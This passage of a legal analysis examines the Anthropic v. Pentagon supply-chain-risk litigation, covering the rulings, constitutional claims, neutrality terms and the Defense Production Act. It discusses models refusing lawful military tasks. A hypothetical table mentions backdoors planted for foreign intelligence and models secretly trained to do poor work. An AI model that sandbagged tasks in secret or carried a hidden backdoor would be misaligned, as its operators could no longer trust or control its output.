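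Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings failed more simply, because the government conceded that no statute supported it. Its lawyers argued that the post announcing the ban had no legal effect, because Hegseth could not have meant to exceed his powers. Lin replied that his words were unqualified and that he had never withdrawn them. The Pentagon could also have enforced the ban quietly, by denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

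The Pentagon had also skipped steps that section 3252 requires in place of the protections suppliers get in debarment. The Secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which ones he considered and why he rejected them. Hegseth stated that no such measures were reasonably available, but he discussed no alternatives in his six identical letters to congressional committees.

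The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganization had given his office the job, but the government did not show that anyone had changed the rule. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind or led Congress to respond.

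The government's conduct also contradicted its stated fears. The record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic from before the dispute became public. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using. Michael also changed his explanation. By March 24, he had dropped his warning about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from model updates.

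The March 4 email is more damaging because the government told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. A customer may reasonably consider a supplier dangerous on one set of terms and acceptable on another, but if no contract could remove the risk, the government's interest in a deal is hard to explain. Lin found that the designation was arbitrary and that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

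Anthropic also sued the agencies that had dropped Claude, under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which prohibits agencies from issuing orders or sanctions that the law does not authorize. The agencies described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping." Lin ruled against nine of them: the Pentagon, Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. She ruled for five others, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions. Her section 558 ruling depends on her holdings that the government violated free speech and due process, so an appeals court that rejected both holdings would probably reverse it too.

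Lin decided to set aside the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban and to issue a permanent injunction. Her decision does not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon can still lawfully end its dealings with Anthropic.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. They traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, in an account reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a military conflict,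 as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported.

At the hearing on May 19, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said the main issue was trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her warning of a "very real prospect of new red lines." Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if the Pentagon did not trust the model, it could stop doing business with the company. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach." *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reports her remark and describes the statute as relatively untested.

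In early June, the Pentagon issued its decision on reconsidering the designation. The court later combined a second petition from Anthropic with the first, and on September 25 it denied both by two votes to one.

FASCSA defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The person must do this so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works. According to National Law Review, Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Training determines how a model behaves, so it is a large part of the model's design. A model that refuses a task also denies the user that function.

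On this reading, it does not matter that a developer added the refusals openly or for safety reasons. Katsas reasoned that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that the statute applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why. He accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. He thought motive mattered under section 3252 because the words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility.

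A good practical argument supports this reading. If a model refuses an instruction during a battle, the soldiers who rely on it are in the same danger whether its designer was a saboteur or a pacifist. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer wrote that a company cannot expect to be part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case.

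The majority also accepted that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic argued that the designation branded it a security threat and that ending its contracts would not have done so. Katsas doubted that the company had suffered much, noting reports that its valuation had passed $900 billion. He thought ending the contracts over the same security concerns would have hurt its reputation just as much. He also accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude.

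The two courts' rulings are harder to reconcile here, because both statutes require nearly the same finding. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had compared the alternatives, whereas Katsas accepted a reason why one alternative would have been slow. The claim of urgency is also questionable. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while other contractors could not use it. The government can answer that replacing software in a working military system takes time. But it is hard to see why the Pentagon could not give 30 days' notice of a removal that would take 180 days, unless it expected serious harm within the first month.

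Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to intentional subversion or deception. She applied the standard rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. Because "or otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce," she thought Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful and the contractor acts in good faith.

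The majority's best answer is that Congress could have copied the 2010 statute but chose different words. It replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate," and courts normally treat such changes as deliberate. "Extract data" also sounds neutral, which slightly supports the majority's reading. But changing "an adversary" to "any person" mainly widens who can create a risk, without settling what they have to do. And if every design choice that limits a product counts as manipulation, it is unclear why Congress mentioned sabotage or malicious functions. Both readings are reasonable, though Henderson's seems to fit the list better.

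### A second supplier whose model refuses requests

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security buys a model from a developer that has never criticized the government. The developer trained the model to refuse to write working malware, because criminals could use it too, and said so in its documentation. A team that protects federal networks asks it for sample malware to test its defenses, and the model refuses.

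The majority's definition covers this developer, regardless of why it added the refusal. The developer is a "person," the model is information technology, and the training shaped the model's design in a way that denies the team a function.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would still have to find that excluding the developer was necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Those findings should be hard to make if the developer offers a version with fewer refusals for government users, as Anthropic does, or if the team can use another model for this one task. The Secretary could reply that sorting acceptable uses from unacceptable ones would be slow and uncertain, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that kind of reasoning from Hegseth. Unless there is a military conflict or other emergency, the Secretary should at least have to give the developer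 notice and 30 days to respond.

The table applies the three judicial readings to other kinds of conduct. The courts ruled only on what Anthropic did, so most of the answers are inferences.

| Would this conduct count as a supply chain risk? | Section 3252, as Lin read it | FASCSA, as the majority read it | FASCSA, as Henderson read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor for a foreign intelligence service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
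| Secretly training a model to do poor work on tasks the developer opposes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Training a model to refuse certain tasks and telling the buyer | No | Yes | No |
| Limiting uses by contract without changing the model | No | Unclear | No |

The third row covers nearly every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The majority's reading also reaches well beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, and could therefore "deny" the government access. Very few suppliers fall outside the definition, so their remaining protection is the required findings, which the D.C. Circuit reviewed with deference to the government.

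The definition depends little on whether a supplier is difficult to work with, as OpenAI's position shows. OpenAI controls its own classifiers, so it has more power to block the Pentagon's requests on a live system than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon agreed to that arrangement, which would make it hard to claim that excluding OpenAI was necessary. But the definition does not mention the buyer's consent, and a later Secretary could object to the arrangement.

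A future court could narrow the ruling to suppliers that keep a restriction after an agency says it needs the restriction removed. That would protect the malware developer if it agreed to supply a different version, but not a developer that refuses to remove its safeguards against biological weapons for any customer, even though such refusals are among the most important for safety.

### What remains in force

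The FASCSA designation is still in effect. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and require contractors to stop using it in their work for the department. Unless a higher court intervenes, the California injunction prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. A civilian agency can therefore buy Claude, or decline to buy it for ordinary reasons such as price.

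The exclusion reaches contractors through FAR clause 52.204-30, changes to individual contracts, and instructions from agencies. National Law Review explains that the clause prohibits a contractor from providing or using covered products "as part of the performance of the contract." This clearly covers an engineer who uses Claude to write code for a Pentagon system. It is less clear whether the clause covers a company-wide accounting tool that runs on Claude, or Claude inside another vendor's software.

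Defense contractors have also received variously worded requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. A careful contractor would find out exactly where it uses Claude and certify no more than its contract requires, because a knowingly false statement could lead to a False Claims Act case. Some companies may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether, voluntarily doing part of what Hegseth's unlawful ban demanded.

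Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government replied on November 18. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, but this one is a better candidate than most because the panel was divided and the statute is little used. A decision to rehear would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the court also suspended it.

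In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin has since issued a permanent injunction, which the government would have to challenge in a new appeal. In the weeks after the D.C. ruling, National Law Review reported no further action in the California case, though the government still had time to appeal. Even if Anthropic won completely in the Ninth Circuit, the FASCSA designation would stay in place, because Congress assigned its review to the D.C. Circuit.

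## Constitutional limits on pressure through contracts

On the constitutional questions, Judge Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no fair chance to respond. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the D.C. Circuit majority found instead that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

Both cases start from the rule that the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom to deal with and on what terms. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), when it rejected a suit by steel companies over the minimum wages that the Secretary of Labor had set for federal suppliers. Anthropic therefore has no constitutional right to sell Claude to the Pentagon. But the government may not use its purchases to do what the Constitution forbids it to do directly, such as silencing a critic.

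### Contractors that criticize their customer

The Supreme Court first worked out this limit for public employees. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had fired a teacher for writing to a newspaper about how the board raised and spent money. The Court ruled for the teacher after weighing his interest in speaking on a matter of public concern against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, a comparison now called the Pickering balance.

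*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this protection to contractors. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, who voted to end his contract. The Court held that a government may not drop a contractor in retaliation for protected speech, though judges should give weight to the government's needs as a customer. It did not decide whether the same rule protects a company that has never had a government contract. Anthropic had a contract, but a startup that criticized the Pentagon before its first bid would be less certain of protection.

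When the government acts as a regulator rather than a customer, courts apply the ordinary retaliation test, which gives officials less leeway. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted anyway, because the Supreme Court requires that the action "would not have been taken absent the retaliatory motive," as quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank.

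### Punishment for criticism, or the result of a failed negotiation

Lin applied the ordinary test because Trump and Hegseth had gone well beyond ending a contract. The government could have stopped buying from Anthropic without forbidding other companies to deal with it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the Pickering balance covers only decisions to keep or end contracts. Lin added that Anthropic would win under that balance too, because the measures were far broader than the stated security concern required.

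Lin relied mainly on the government's own words as evidence of motive, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes them at length. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael complained in his risk memo that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and had become increasingly hostile in the press. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage an ordinary company from speaking.

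The government argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the trouble began only when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. That history is the government's best evidence, and it supports a serious objection to Lin's ruling. If publicizing a refusal made it protected speech, any supplier could shield itself from the consequences by going to the press. In March, Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already questioned whether the dispute was about speech.

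Lin answered that negotiations with the government can raise matters of great public concern, and that Amodei was discussing both one contract and the proper limits on government use of AI. Her ruling protects his public statements but leaves the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms. She also pointed to the Pentagon's earlier acceptance of the usage limits. That history gives Anthropic only limited help, because it does not show how the Pentagon would have reacted to a refusal.

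The timing and breadth of the measures are stronger evidence. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. The government pointed out that it had kept negotiating after he spoke, which would be odd if his speech had angered it. Lin thought the record showed a private negotiation that was going fairly well alongside a public campaign to make an example of the company.

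The D.C. majority answered the speech claim by attributing the designation to Anthropic's refusal, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably once Anthropic refused to allow the two uses. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

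Yet the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports. The two rulings are compatible partly because the courts reviewed different actions.

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the section 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation |
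| Who had to stop using Claude | Every agency, and any company that does business with the military | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it |
| Main reason the court found | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the terms, and the restrictions it trains into Claude |
| Evidence that mattered most | The two posts, the memo's complaints about the press, and the timing | Anthropic's own account of how it restricts Claude, and the unresolved contract dispute |

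The insults appear in the orders that Lin was reviewing, whereas in the Washington case they were background to a narrower decision. A contract dispute is also a much less plausible explanation for a ban covering every agency and every military supplier than for one limited to the Pentagon's own work.

The courts' readings of the two statutes probably also influenced their constitutional rulings. Under the majority's reading of FASCSA, training a model to refuse tasks can by itself make a supplier a risk, so Hegseth had a lawful reason to exclude Anthropic even if he was also angry. Lin read section 3252 to require something like sabotage, which left the government without a lawful reason and made Anthropic's speech the most likely explanation. But the retaliation test is whether Hegseth would have excluded a company that had not criticized the Pentagon, and a lawful reason shows only that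 he could have. Because Anthropic refused the terms and criticized the Pentagon at the same time, the record cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

A more careful administration could make retaliation much harder to prove. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim against an order that contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate basis in national security, even though the talking points released with it included hostile remarks. If Hegseth had cited only the failed negotiation and limited the exclusion to Pentagon systems, Lin would have had difficulty reaching the same ruling.

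Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, although *Umbehr* nearly settles the question.

### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

Retaliation cases concern punishment for past speech, while the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions covers demands about future speech that the government attaches to a benefit it could have withheld.

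The leading case on funding is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups that fight HIV and AIDS abroad, but required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Supreme Court held the requirement unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for, which are generally allowed, from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. He admitted that the distinction is not always clear, but concluded that this requirement plainly controlled speech outside the program, because a group cannot profess a belief when spending federal money and then disown it the rest of the time.

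Under this test, "any lawful use" is a fairly ordinary condition. It defines what the Pentagon is buying, and a developer that accepts it can still argue publicly for a ban on autonomous weapons. A clause that required the developer to endorse the Pentagon's AI policy, or to stop criticizing it, would be unconstitutional in almost any form. Anthropic was sensible to base its main speech claim on retaliation, because the contract term alone did not restrict what the company could say.

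The test would be harder to apply to a clause that barred a developer from publishing safety research about a model it had sold to the government. The Pentagon has a good reason to keep its own classified test results secret, but a much weaker reason to restrict research on the commercial version, because the clause would then control speech outside the purchase.

### Pressure on customers and partners

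In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, targeted its speech by pressuring its business partners. She allegedly told insurers she would go easier on their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, a reasonable person would understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

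Officials may still criticize a company and urge others to avoid it. Trump's description of Anthropic as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would not have violated *Vullo* if he had attached no consequences to it. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic did carry a consequence, because a company that ignored it risked losing its military business.

Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that the government had affected only "business practices and relationships" and therefore not speech, but she did not base her ruling on the case's test for coercion. Her findings nevertheless fit that test well. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to the military.

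The FASCSA designation also puts pressure on third parties, but only in their work for the Pentagon, and Congress authorized that kind of exclusion, so a *Vullo* claim against it would be considerably weaker. The claim would be stronger if officials used the designation to demand that contractors stop using Claude in all their work, as some of the broadly worded certification requests might suggest.

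### Notice before the label

The Fifth Amendment prevents the government from taking away life, liberty or property without due process of law. A damaged reputation is not enough by itself to support a due process claim. Under the "stigma-plus" test, a company must show that the government stigmatized it and also took away a legal right or status. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), for example, a state law let officials post the names of people they considered excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor.

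Lin found both elements. The section 3252 designation labeled Anthropic an "adversary" of the United States, and the government's measures took away its right to be considered for federal work equally with other suppliers. That right is narrower than a right to win a contract, which no supplier has. The government argued that Anthropic was unlikely to have suffered a stigma because its revenue had kept growing. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth figures came from April and June, after her preliminary injunction had blocked the measures.

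Once a company has such an interest, the government must normally explain its reasons and hear the company's answer before acting, unless the matter is urgent. Freezing a suspected terrorist group's bank account is the standard exception, because a warning would let the group move its money. Lin found no comparable urgency here. The Pentagon decides when to install each new version of Claude, so it could have delayed an update while it heard from Anthropic.

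A hearing could also have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models. The company had 30 days to appeal the section 3252 designation after it was made, but Trump's and Hegseth's posts provided no way to appeal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can often skip advance notice under section 3252, because many of the statute's likely targets are foreign and lack due process rights.

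The D.C. majority thought advance notice would have made no difference. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority's view that an earlier process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That view is easier to defend under the majority's reading of the statute than under Lin's. If the risk is that Anthropic openly trains its models to refuse some requests, both sides already agreed on the central fact, and it hardly matters whether Anthropic can reach a deployed model.

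Even so, Anthropic could have used a hearing to propose a less drastic remedy, such as removing Claude only from weapons systems. The majority's reasoning is also in tension with *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit decided five weeks earlier, on August 18. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond, and refused to presume that a response would have had no effect. Officials can always say that nothing would have changed their minds, so a broad harmless-error rule would leave little of the right to be heard.

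Anthropic argues that the panel departed from the circuit's due process cases. The government replies that the dispute raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the panel's definition of a supply chain risk covers nearly every frontier developer. But winning on due process alone might not help Anthropic much. In *Hesai* and two earlier cases about terrorist designations, the D.C. Circuit told the government to redo the process correctly and left the label in place in the meantime.

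### Why the separation-of-powers claim failed

Anthropic also argued that no statute or constitutional provision let Trump order every agency to stop using its technology. The argument superficially resembles the one in *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. Lin rejected it because of how Anthropic framed it and how little support the company offered.

In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Otherwise, every dispute over a statute's meaning would become a constitutional case. Anthropic cited four statutes on exclusion from federal contracting only as examples and did not claim that Trump had violated any particular one. In *Nebraska v. Su*, by contrast, the challengers argued that the contractor minimum wage exceeded what the Procurement Act allows.

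Without a statutory claim, Anthropic had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded the powers the Constitution gives him directly. Its brief references to Congress's control over spending were not enough. The President supervises the executive branch and commands the armed forces, so he at least plausibly has the authority to tell agencies which software to stop using. Such an instruction intrudes on Congress's role much less obviously than seizing a private steel mill does.

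Lin's order still prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, because the directive was retaliatory and denied due process. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that each of her First Amendment, due process and statutory holdings would support the relief on its own. But she did not hold that a President lacks the power to order a government-wide ban on a developer. Another such ban might survive if the President gave a lawful reason, followed a fair process and complied with the purchasing statutes. A future challenger would do better to identify a specific statute on competition or debarment and explain how the President violated it.

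### Does a neutrality rule regulate the product or the developer?

The neutrality terms in the "woke AI" order raise a different First Amendment question, because they concern the content of a model's output. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" a model should not favor, so critics can argue that it targets one side's ideas. Lin did not decide whether the government had discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint, and her ruling offers little guidance here.

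The government can reasonably argue that a neutrality clause specifies the product it is buying and does not regulate the developer's speech. When an agency's chatbot answers a question about benefits, the public takes the answer as the agency's, and a government may choose its own message. An agency can likewise reject a speechwriter's draft that it considers slanted.

But developers make many choices about how a model discusses politics, and those choices resemble editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform can engage in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the government may not force private speakers to adopt the government's idea of ideological balance. The laws in *Moody* applied to platforms whether or not they sold anything to the state, and the Court did not decide how its reasoning applies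 to AI. If the President imposed the same neutrality rule on every chatbot in the country, the developers would have a strong First Amendment case.

A developer could also claim that the government is making it create a message it disagrees with. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) suggested that Anthropic could rely on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 decision that a state could not force a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. The comparison works best when the government threatens to compel a developer to build a different model, because a buyer that offers a contract and accepts a refusal has not compelled anyone.

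The 2013 funding case provides the most useful test for neutrality terms. If a developer can satisfy the clause with a separate government version or its own system prompt, the condition stays within the purchase and is probably lawful. That argument is weaker if the developer can comply only by retraining the base model that all its customers use, because the government would then be using its money to shape what the model says to millions of people outside the program. The order's exception for judgments that users can readily see reduces this problem, but an agency could still create it by accepting only retraining as compliance.

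**Diversity certifications.** Litigation over Executive Order 14173, which Trump signed on January 21, 2025, shows how courts handle a political condition on contractors. The order requires contractors to certify that they do not operate diversity programs that violate federal antidiscrimination law. They must also agree that compliance with that law is material to payment, so a contractor that certifies falsely can be liable under the False Claims Act. The certification covers all of a company's programs, including those the government does not fund.

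Trial courts disagreed about the certification in 2025. A federal judge in Maryland blocked it as a restriction on speech. A judge in Chicago barred the Labor Department from enforcing it against Chicago Women in Trades, a nonprofit that trains women for construction jobs. He relied partly on the 2013 case because the certification covered programs outside the federal grant, and he worried that the government had not explained which programs it considered illegal. In a case brought by the National Urban League, a judge in Washington, D.C., declined to block the certification.

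The Fourth Circuit vacated the Maryland injunction in February 2026. It reasoned that contractors were certifying only that they obeyed existing law, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to operate an illegal program. Because the plaintiffs had challenged the certification in all its applications, a contractor punished for a lawful program could still bring a narrower case. The plaintiffs who challenged Trump's separate March 2026 order on contractors' diversity programs later dropped their suit.

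Both the government and AI developers can draw on this comparison. The neutrality terms cover only the model an agency buys, so they intrude less on the rest of the company than the certification does. But no general federal law requires a chatbot to be politically neutral, so the government cannot defend the terms as a promise to obey existing law. It would have to defend neutrality as a product specification.

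Both policies also make contractors cautious by combining a vague standard with the threat of a fraud case. A company may cancel lawful diversity programs because it cannot tell which ones are illegal. A developer that does not know which answers an official will call ideological may train its model to avoid the subject for all users. A challenge to the neutrality terms would be strongest with evidence that they affected other users, for example that a contracting officer rejected a separate government version and insisted on changes to the commercial model.

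## Compelling or blocking a developer through production and export law

An AI developer that dislikes the government's purchasing terms can decline to sell, but two other bodies of law can take that choice away. The Defense Production Act lets the President require companies to accept government orders, and export controls let the Commerce Department stop them from giving foreigners access to technology. In 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic but issued no order. It did use export controls, and the company's newest public model was unavailable worldwide for more than two weeks.

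### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act had seven titles when Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says Congress let four expire in 1953, including those on requisitioning property and setting prices and wages. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III pays companies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

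Under Title I, the President can require companies to put contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of their other work. He can also make a company accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. A separate clause in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for the same purpose.

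The Pentagon uses the priority power routinely. NDIA, a defense industry association, says that nearly all Pentagon contracts carry a "DO" rating, which moves them ahead of unrated commercial orders when the supplier could not otherwise deliver on time. A few programs carry a "DX" rating, which puts their orders ahead of all others. An AI company with a rated order would have to handle the Pentagon's requests first when computing capacity runs short.

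The Commerce Department administers the rating system. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the department's regulations let a company reject a rated order if it does not supply the item ordered or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Commerce can direct otherwise in both cases.

The allocation power is broader and much less familiar to courts. The government used it in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers, and during the COVID-19 pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Under a limit Congress added in the early 1950s, the President may not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to defense, and the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting civilian buyers. In 1991 Congress added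 "services" to the allocation power but not to this limit, which still covers only "material." The government could therefore argue that the limit does not apply to a service such as Claude.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers are temporary. They lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), draft text for a stopgap spending law, moved the date to December 11, 2026, when the powers will lapse unless Congress acts again. President Trump signed the stopgap on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that he used the Act on October 22 to make funding available for oil production.

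A lapse would mostly affect new contracts. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law-firm note, explains that agencies could not issue new rated contracts, though they could arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts already rated. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that do not expire, which do not include the priority power or the information-gathering power.

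### Biden's reports on large training runs

Section 705, the information-gathering power in Title VII, lets the President demand records and reports needed to carry out the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act for AI in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training very large models that could pose serious security risks. The initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any publicly known model was thought to have used at the time. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. The order did not require a model to pass those tests, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a release.

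Republicans called this use of the Act "overreach," and no court settled whether the Act allowed it. Their best argument was that Congress wrote section 705 for surveys of industrial capacity, but Biden used it for continuing oversight of a new technology. The government could reply that it must ask AI companies for information to judge what they can do for national defense and how their models might threaten it.

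In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. Developers no longer had to report training runs or test results to the government, so officials had to rely on voluntary disclosure. But section 705 did not change, so a later President could restore the requirement with a new order while the Act is in force.

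### Could the Act compel a different Claude?

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic as essential to national security and so compel it to supply Claude without its two usage limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Press reports suggested that he meant to use Title I, which Rozenshtein called "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting requirement.

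A priority rating alone would have done little for Hegseth, because the Pentagon was already using Claude and was not waiting behind other customers. He wanted different contract terms, and the Pentagon might also have wanted a model that refused less, a demand the law treats differently.

**Removing the contract terms.** The government could argue that Claude without the usage limits is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. The limits existed only in the contract, so removing them would have required no engineering. The regulations normally let a supplier insist on its regular terms, but Commerce can override that rule, and the allocation power expressly lets the President set conditions.

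Anthropic would answer that its usage limits are part of the service and that it offers nobody a version of Claude without them. It could also point to Title I, which lets the President require companies to accept contracts "for the purpose of assuring such priority." That wording suggests a power over the order in which a company does its work, and much less clearly a power over the contract's terms. The allocation power may not fit the dispute, because allocating something usually means dividing a limited supply among users, and the Pentagon did not complain of a shortage of Claude.

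Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favored the government, while Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk." The government probably has the stronger argument. Congress clearly meant the Act to override some of a supplier's preferences, and a change in terms doesn't require the supplier's staff to do anything new.

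**Retraining the model.** New terms might not have given the government what it wanted, since a model can refuse a task that its contract allows. An order to train those refusals out of Claude would be much harder to defend. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, reports that agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency think they can force companies to accept contracts for products the companies do not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it did not. The major questions doctrine gives courts another reason to read the Act narrowly.

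The Act's text gives the government some support because it defines services to include developing a critical technology item. Anthropic already trains Claude Gov for the government, so it would struggle to claim that it never performs custom training as a service. The company could argue that it has never trained a model for either of the two disputed uses.

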